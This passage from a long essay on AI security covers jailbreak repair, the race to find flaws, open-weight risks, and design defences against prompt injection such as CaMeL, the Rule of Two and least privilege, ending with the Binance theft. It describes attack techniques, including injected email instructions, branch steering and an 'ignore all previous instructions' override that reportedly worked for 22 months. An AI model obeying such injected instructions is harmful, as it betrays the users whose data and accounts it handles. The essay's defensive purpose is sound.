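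These are large effects for so few examples. But Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions in advance, while a real attacker would keep adjusting the jailbreak until it got past the new classifier. The researchers also say the approach works in practice only if the developer notices the jailbreak quickly and a single harmful answer isn't enough to cause a disaster. Rapid repair is more useful when an attacker needs many exchanges with the model or tries the jailbreak on something mild first.

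Developers have since adopted the method. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses it in its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter set of protections for more capable models. The paper also shows that attackers can target the repair process, so that process needs its own safeguards.

A repair can become less effective over time. Piet and colleagues trained a classifier on one month of jailbreaks from early 2023 and did not update it. It missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 per cent nine months later. In another experiment, weekly retraining reduced the misses from 4 per cent to 0.3 per cent, while the classifier wrongly flagged only one harmless request in a thousand.

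That decline is the nearest thing here to a crack growth curve, and a developer could use one like it to decide how often to retrain. But it describes the hobbyists of 2023, and Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the classifier. The weekly retraining also used the classifier's own predictions instead of new human labels, which works while jailbreaks change gradually. If the classifier labelled a completely new kind of jailbreak as harmless, it would be retrained on that error the following week. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second monitor, which checks whether a suspicious prompt also gets a model to answer other harmful questions. It missed 4.1 per cent of jailbreaks and raised more false alarms than the classifier, but it caught some new attacks that the classifier had missed.

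*GuardrailAgent* (November 2026) describes a defence that searches the web and research papers for new jailbreaks and updates itself from what it finds. Such a system might well have caught the V3.2 jailbreak, which was on social media, but it cannot find a jailbreak that its discoverer keeps private.

### The race to find flaws first

Suppose defenders find a given flaw three times as fast as attackers do. Suppose also that each side's chance of finding it on any day stays the same however long the search has lasted. Attackers then find it first with probability

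1/(1 + 3) = 25 per cent.

With 20 such flaws, the probability that attackers are first to at least one is

1 − 0.75^20 = 0.997, or 99.7 per cent.

Defenders would need an enormous lead to make this unlikely:

| Defenders' speed relative to attackers | Attackers first to a given flaw | Attackers first to at least one of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25% | 99.7% |
| 10 times | 9.1% | 85% |
| 100 times | 1.0% | 18% |
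| 390 times | 0.26% | 5% |

The last column assumes that the 20 races are independent, which is probably not quite true. An attacker who is good enough to find one flaw first will probably find others, and one patch may close several. If the same side won every race, attackers would be first to at least one flaw only 25 per cent of the time, and the real figure is presumably between that and the one in the column. On average, attackers find five of the 20 flaws first whether or not the races are independent.

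The calculation also treats a flaw as safe as soon as defenders find it. If defenders take 30 days on average to find each flaw and attackers take 90, attackers find a given flaw first 25 per cent of the time. If the patch takes another two weeks, the chance that attackers find the flaw before it is patched rises to 36 per cent. With a two-day patch, it is 27 per cent.

A developer that cannot find every flaw before attackers do can still shorten the time attackers have to exploit one. In this example, defenders who rely on their own search take another 30 days on average to find a flaw that attackers already have, which adds up to 150 days for five flaws. If the developer monitors use and blocks each jailbreak within two days, the total is at most 10 days.

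### Whether repairs use up the flaws

Defenders' prospects look better if each repair leaves noticeably fewer flaws to find. Software researchers argued in the 2000s about whether repairs do this. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla found no clear sign in vulnerability records that the number of remaining flaws was falling. Repairing 10 flaws halves the number left for attackers to find in a program with 20, but makes almost no difference in a program with 10,000, where announcing the repairs may help attackers more than the repairs hurt them.

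Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of the operating system OpenBSD over seven and a half years. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported in that time, 62 per cent were in code that had been there from the start, and reports of these old flaws fell significantly. Fewer reports could also mean that fewer people were looking, but the result suggests that patient repair can reduce the number of flaws in a stable program.

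AI models are seldom stable for that long because developers replace them every few months, and V4-Pro shows that a new model can inherit an old flaw. Repairs may accumulate better in classifiers, because a developer can put the same classifier in front of the next model. AISI's testers took far longer to break the newer of two models, which could mean that the easiest jailbreaks are running out. But a request can be worded in so many ways that Rescorla's view seems the safer assumption for now.

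A developer could estimate the number of flaws by comparing the findings of independent red teams, much as biologists estimate a fish population by marking some fish, releasing them and counting how many turn up in a second catch. If two teams each find 20 jailbreaks and 10 are the same, the estimate is 20 × 20/10 = 40. If only one is the same, the estimate is 400. Teams that read the same forums will overlap more than they would by chance, so the estimate would tend to be too low. The developer would also have to decide when two prompts count as the same flaw. The present non-disclosure agreements would make the comparison hard for anyone but the developer.

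### Open weights

DeepSeek (2026) announced that it would retire V4-Pro on its own service from 14 September by sending all requests for it to the newer V4.1-Flash, giving performance, cost and speed as the reasons. The change did not affect copies of V4-Pro that people had already downloaded, and the jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test will go on working on those copies for as long as anyone keeps them.

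The maker of an open-weight model has no connection to the computers that other people run it on, so it cannot delete their copies, monitor their use or force them to install a corrected version. A classifier doesn't help much either, because whoever runs the model can leave it out. They may not even need a jailbreak, since *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) describes the guardrails of open-weight models as easily removed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes AISI's warning of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Attackers no longer have to win the race described above, because a flaw they find years later will still be there. The danger from an old model can still fall as people patch the software it is able to attack.

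The developer's best chance to limit the harm is therefore before release. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, used that chance with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had noticed its model getting steadily better at exploiting software vulnerabilities during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in a later stage of training. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

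Moonshot then measured the effect on real, recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel. For each one, the model got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
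|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The resulting model solves more than twice as many of these tasks as its predecessor, and anyone can now download its weights from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face. Much of the skill seems to come with general programming ability, so removing more of it might have reduced the coding performance that Moonshot was advertising.

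Moonshot defends the release by comparing it with what attackers can already get. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company did not want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company also expects open models to help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The comparison partly supports Moonshot, because V4.1-Flash was already available and scored higher. But it can also hide a gradual increase in risk, as can the moving baseline in Anthropic's severity scale.

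Even so, removing an ability protects against jailbreaks in a way that refusal training cannot, because no prompt can unlock a skill the model does not have. This holds even for jailbreaks that nobody has found yet. Someone with the model's weights could train it on the missing material, but that takes more skill and money than copying a prompt from social media.

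## Prompt injection in AI agents: limiting what a deceived model can do

Moonshot could remove some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill because most users can do without it, but the maker of an email assistant cannot remove its ability to read and send mail. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, asks what happens if a stranger emails such an assistant and tells it to forward all its owner's mail to someone else. The approach closest to fail-safe design is to assume that an email like this will sometimes deceive the model, and to limit what the model can then do.

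In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C advises designers to rely mainly on ordinary software that restricts the system's actions, and less on keeping malicious text away from the model.

### Why databases have a clean fix and language models do not

SQL is a language for sending instructions to databases. Suppose a website asks for a customer's surname and pastes the reply into an instruction to look up that customer. An attacker can type a surname followed by a quotation mark and a second instruction, and the database carries out both. Attackers have used this technique, called SQL injection, for nearly 30 years.

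The fix is a parameterised query. The website sends the database an instruction with a gap for the surname, and sends the surname separately. The database interprets the instruction before filling the gap, so it treats anything the attacker typed as a surname.

A language model does not separate instructions from data, because it receives everything as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark the email as data or train the model to give it less weight. David C expects such methods to make attacks harder, but he doubts that anyone will ever solve prompt injection as completely as SQL injection, and he warns against products that claim to stop it. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of breaches. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their software.

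David C suggests treating the model as a confused deputy, a program that has more access than the person making a request and can be tricked into using that access for them. For example, a stranger cannot read the owner's mail, but the owner's assistant can. In ordinary software, a programmer can fix this by making the program check whether each requester is allowed to make the request. A language model cannot reliably tell whose request it is following, so he calls it "inherently confusable".

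A designer should assume that an attacker might gain direct use of every tool the model can call. If an organisation cannot tolerate the risk that remains after it has limited those tools, David C says the task may not suit a language model. This advice is sound, but it will be hard to follow for a company that has already promised customers an AI agent.

### The case for changing the design

In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that developers should change the design of AI systems instead of patching one attack after another. They compare prompt injection to memory corruption, in which an attacker's input overwrites part of a running program. Mistakes in programs written in C or C++ can allow this. Despite decades of defences, these errors still make up about 70 per cent of reported vulnerabilities. Languages such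 as Rust and Python largely prevent them.

Williams-King and colleagues argue that the attacker wins in both cases because the system has no firm boundary between data and instructions, and because a new attack takes far fewer resources to develop than a new defence. They report that a plain request to ignore all previous instructions worked on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months. Security added late also tends to leave gaps. For instance, the internet's routing system was not designed with security in mind, so a dishonest network operator can announce false routes and divert other people's traffic.

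Patches are more useful than this comparison suggests, as Peng and colleagues showed with their rapid repairs. But when an agent has access to a bank account, an attacker needs only one variant that the patches don't block.

Rigorous design is also expensive. Williams-King and colleagues cite a 400,000-line NASA program that costs about $30 million a year. It has 0.01 errors per 1,000 lines, or about four in total, while ordinary professional code of that length would have 6,000 to 20,000 errors. Most companies would not pay for that rigor across a whole product, but they might pay for it in the small part that decides whether a payment goes through. The language model can then remain unreliable, as long as it cannot bypass that part.

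### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program only the access it needs. An assistant that summarises mail needs to read mail but not send or delete it. David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A model reading a stranger's email should therefore not be able to send mail from the owner's account, because the stranger is not allowed to.

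The rule would prevent a great deal of harm, but it would also stop the assistant from answering that email on its own. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

A cap on the damage is often less restrictive. Suppose a shop's agent can give refunds of up to $50 each and no more than 20 a day across all customers. The most it can lose in a day is

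20 × $50 = $1,000,

even if an attacker controls every word the model writes. This is the agent's equivalent of residual strength, since the shop knows what it can withstand with the model completely compromised. But ordinary software has to enforce both limits. If the shop only tells the model in its prompt to keep refunds below $50, a deceived model may ignore the instruction.

Narrow permissions also make attacks easier to notice. Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so David C recommends watching for failed tool calls. An agent with permission to do everything would produce fewer of these warnings.

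### Human approval

Another option is to have a person approve each risky action. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that someone who asked for an email will probably be willing to check it before it is sent. Checking is easy on a desktop computer but much harder through a voice assistant. Even a careful reader can miss private data that an attack has encoded in invisible characters.

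A greater danger is that tired or overloaded people approve requests without reading them. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day over 250 working days, and one of those 50,000 requests is malicious. At five seconds each, the approver spends about 69 hours a year looking for it and will probably become complacent, like the aircraft inspectors who never find a crack.

If the agent requests approval only four times a day, the approver can take a full minute over each request and still need about 17 hours a year. The designer then has to decide which actions need no approval, and an attacker can look for ways to do harm with those. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider exempting internal email. This would keep private data inside the organisation, but a hijacked assistant could still email a coworker and ask them to ignore a security alert.

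### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's Rule of Two, published in October 2025, helps a designer decide when an agent needs supervision. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- It processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs to read untrusted content, access private data, and send messages or take other actions should not run without human approval or some other reliable check. An email assistant that reads and answers its owner's mail does all three. Its developer could limit one of these by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, blocking its access to the rest of the mailbox while it reads a stranger's email, or having it write drafts that the owner sends.

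The rule is easy to apply and works well against data theft, because a thief needs the agent to read the hidden instruction, reach the data and send it out. It does less against other harms. An agent that reads web pages and posts on a company's public account has no private data to leak, but it could still post something false. The recruiter's model in David C's example cannot take actions, but a hidden instruction can still make it recommend the wrong candidate.

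### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from a stricter principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to build agents that come close to this:

| Pattern | How it works | What an attack can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the data, because the model does not read it |
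| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted data | Change the details, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and can return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get one document wrongly classified |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools; another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Change the text that the second model returns |
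| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the task, which then runs on the untrusted data | Change the data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, such as the choice of database query |

An agent might have to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files and also sends the email, instructions in a single malicious file can make it send other files to the attacker. With map-reduce, a separate copy of the model reads each file and outputs only whether that file is an invoice. At worst, the malicious file is wrongly classified as an invoice, which an attacker could also achieve with a fake invoice.

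A fixed plan protects less if its tools are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a file assistant whose plan allows only a search command and a move command. Hidden text could still get the assistant to find sensitive files and put them on a public network drive, even though both commands sound harmless.

A fixed plan makes an agent less useful when its next step should depend on what it has just read. This is seldom the case for an email assistant, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect it to lose little usefulness in most cases. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because it can no longer check whether the results answer the question. The researchers doubt that any general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend building agents for narrower tasks. This advice is much less helpful to someone who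 wants a single assistant for everything than to a company that knows exactly what it wants an agent to do.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is a fuller version of the code-then-execute pattern. It builds on Willison's proposal in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) to separate the model that acts from the model that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that this separation protects the plan but may not protect the data. An attacker who cannot make the agent send an extra email may still be able to change the address on one it was already going to send.

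CaMeL has three parts. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A reading model extracts information from untrusted text and has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It also tags every piece of data with its source and who may read it.

Suppose a user asks CaMeL to send today's schedule to her boss, John, and an outsider has sent her a calendar invitation with a hidden instruction to send the schedule to a different address.

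1. The planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a program with three steps: read today's calendar, put the entries in order, and email the result to John.
2. The interpreter reads the calendar and tags the entries as coming from there. The planning model never sees them.
3. The reading model puts the entries in order and comes across the hidden instruction. It may be deceived, but all it can do is return text, which the interpreter stores under a name such as "schedule".
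4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the tags against its security rules. John's address came from the user, and if the rules allow him to see her calendar, the email goes to him.

The hidden instruction may have changed the message, even though it has not added a recipient. John might read that a meeting has moved when it has not. The text could also contain a new prompt injection aimed at John's assistant.

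The tags matter more if the user asks CaMeL to send the schedule to whoever requested it in yesterday's email. The address now comes from untrusted text, and an attacker could have made the reading model return the wrong one. The interpreter can detect that a private schedule is about to go to an address from an untrusted source. According to TechSpot, it can block the action or ask the user to confirm it. Asking brings back the problem of tired approvers, but the interpreter can at least show the user why this address is suspicious.

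CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add a step to the plan or send data where the rules forbid. The interpreter provides this protection, so the model does not have to be any harder to deceive than before. CaMeL does not guarantee that the data is true, and it depends on somebody having written sensible rules. It also does not protect against a malicious instruction in the user's own request, such as one the user copied from a website without reading it.

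### Successors to CaMeL

An email task needs only a few steps, whereas an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking may need dozens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to this kind of work. The planning model has to write the whole program before it sees the screen, so it must anticipate what might appear there. Its plans became much longer than those for the AgentDojo test tasks:

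| Average per plan | AgentDojo tasks | Computer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a language model's judgement | 1.9 | 24.2 |

A branch is a point where a program does one thing or another depending on what it finds. Two yes-or-no branches in a row allow four routes, but 24 allow 2^24, or almost 17 million, and nobody could check each of those for harm by hand.

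Branches also give an attacker some influence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents that pass tasks to one another, calls this branch steering. Untrusted data cannot add to the instructions one agent gives another, so the overall plan stays fixed, but the data can still determine which branch the agents take. Suppose a plan pays an invoice if it comes from a known supplier and otherwise sends it to a manager. An attacker who convinces the reading model that the supplier is known gets paid without adding any steps to the plan.

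An attack can also leave the agent's plan unchanged but make the agent carry it out on the wrong object. *Secure-CUA* (2026) describes an attack that misleads the model that finds buttons on the screen, to try to make an agent downvote one forum post when its user wanted to upvote another. A program can name the button in advance, but the agent has to look at an untrusted page to locate it.

CaMeLoT adds temporal logic, a way of writing exact rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before it runs. A rule might require approval before any payment. This should help with long plans, because software can check far more routes than a person can. The check cannot help if the model misjudges what is on the page once the plan is running.

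These results suggest that CaMeL suits tasks with few steps and clearly labelled data. An agent that navigates web pages depends on the judgement of a model that reads untrusted material, so a fixed plan protects it much less.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. They used one of the company's own AI tools during the attack. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denied the accusation. The attackers reached the tool through an employee's hijacked computer, and news accounts of Binance's investigation describe no prompt injection. The theft is still a useful test of narrow permissions, which are meant to limit the damage however an attacker gets control.

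Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, gives the sequence of events:

1. In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had learned what he and his colleagues did.
2. In September, a second engineer took part in a fake job interview and ran a malicious coding assignment on his work computer.
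3. On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and the internal AI tool to take over the computers of the first engineer and a third one. On the first engineer's computer they found a token, a kind of digital pass, that let its holder install software on Binance's systems.
4. On 29 October, they used the stolen credentials from the third engineer's computer to install a program that set off the theft.

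Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the program ran against the service that signs transactions from Binance's wallets. Five wallets sent out 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes. The next day, Binance said in its *Security Incident Update* that it had found no evidence that the wallets' secret keys had leaked. The signing service seems to have been an ordinary confused deputy, which used its own authority to sign transactions for someone who lacked that authority.

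Narrower permissions for the AI tool might have stopped the attackers on 20 October. If the tool had been able to do only what the second engineer could do himself, it should not have helped them reach the wallet team's computers unless he already had access to them. But the attackers had been at work since June and might have found another way. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal says none of the other steps required an AI model.

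Segal also lists an "over-broad deployment permission" among those steps, and narrowing it would probably have helped more. If installing software next to the signing service had required a second person's approval, the stolen token would not have been enough, whether or not an AI tool had helped the attackers get it.

A limit on the signing service would have reduced the loss even if everything else had failed. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Under a hypothetical limit of $50 million an hour, the attackers could have taken at most about $200 million, or 3 per cent of what they took. The limit would also have had to cover changes to who controls an account, because the attackers used 50 signed transactions to manipulate one account. Suspending withdrawals did not stop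 all the transfers, and Binance had to work out new procedures for revoking the attackers' authorisations during the theft. A company could prepare and rehearse such procedures in advance. With a limit in place, customers making large legitimate withdrawals would sometimes have to wait.

Binance has since rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (2026) reports that co-chief executive Yi He said the company had loosened some permissions during that year's push to adopt AI. Binance now plans to give employees only the information their jobs require. The loss of usefulness under least privilege is therefore a practical problem, because it gives companies a reason to remove the limits again. Nobody has shown that the attackers used the loosened permissions.

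### Harmful actions and harmful answers

All these designs limit what a model does, so they cannot contain harm caused by the answer itself. FAR.AI's testers needed only text from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If a model explains how to make a chemical weapon, blocking its access to email, capping refunds or holding it to a fixed plan does not reduce the harm.

Some harmful answers are still easy to contain because the person who reads them is the victim. A recruiter who gets a suspiciously high score can read the CV before inviting the candidate, and John can ask whether the meeting has really moved. In a jailbreak, the reader wants the harmful answer, so asking that user to approve it is useless. The developer has to limit who can use the model, block the answer with a classifier, or remove the knowledge in training, as Moonshot tried to do.

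The architecture that Williams-King and colleagues want is also harder to build for a model's answers than for its actions, because nobody has an exact definition of a dangerous explanation. A memory-safe language, by comparison, works because its designers can define exactly which parts of memory a program may write to, and CaMeL's interpreter can check whether an email address came from the user.

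Many agents can cause both kinds of harm. A developer can run a coding agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment, so that any attack program it writes cannot reach a live system from there, but the user can still copy the program and run it elsewhere. An answer can also trigger an action without the model using any tool. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe chatbots that leak private data through an image in their reply, because the user's device contacts the attacker's server to fetch it. The designer can prevent this with an ordinary permission that blocks images from unknown servers, but that would not have prevented any of the answers V4-Pro gave FAR.AI.
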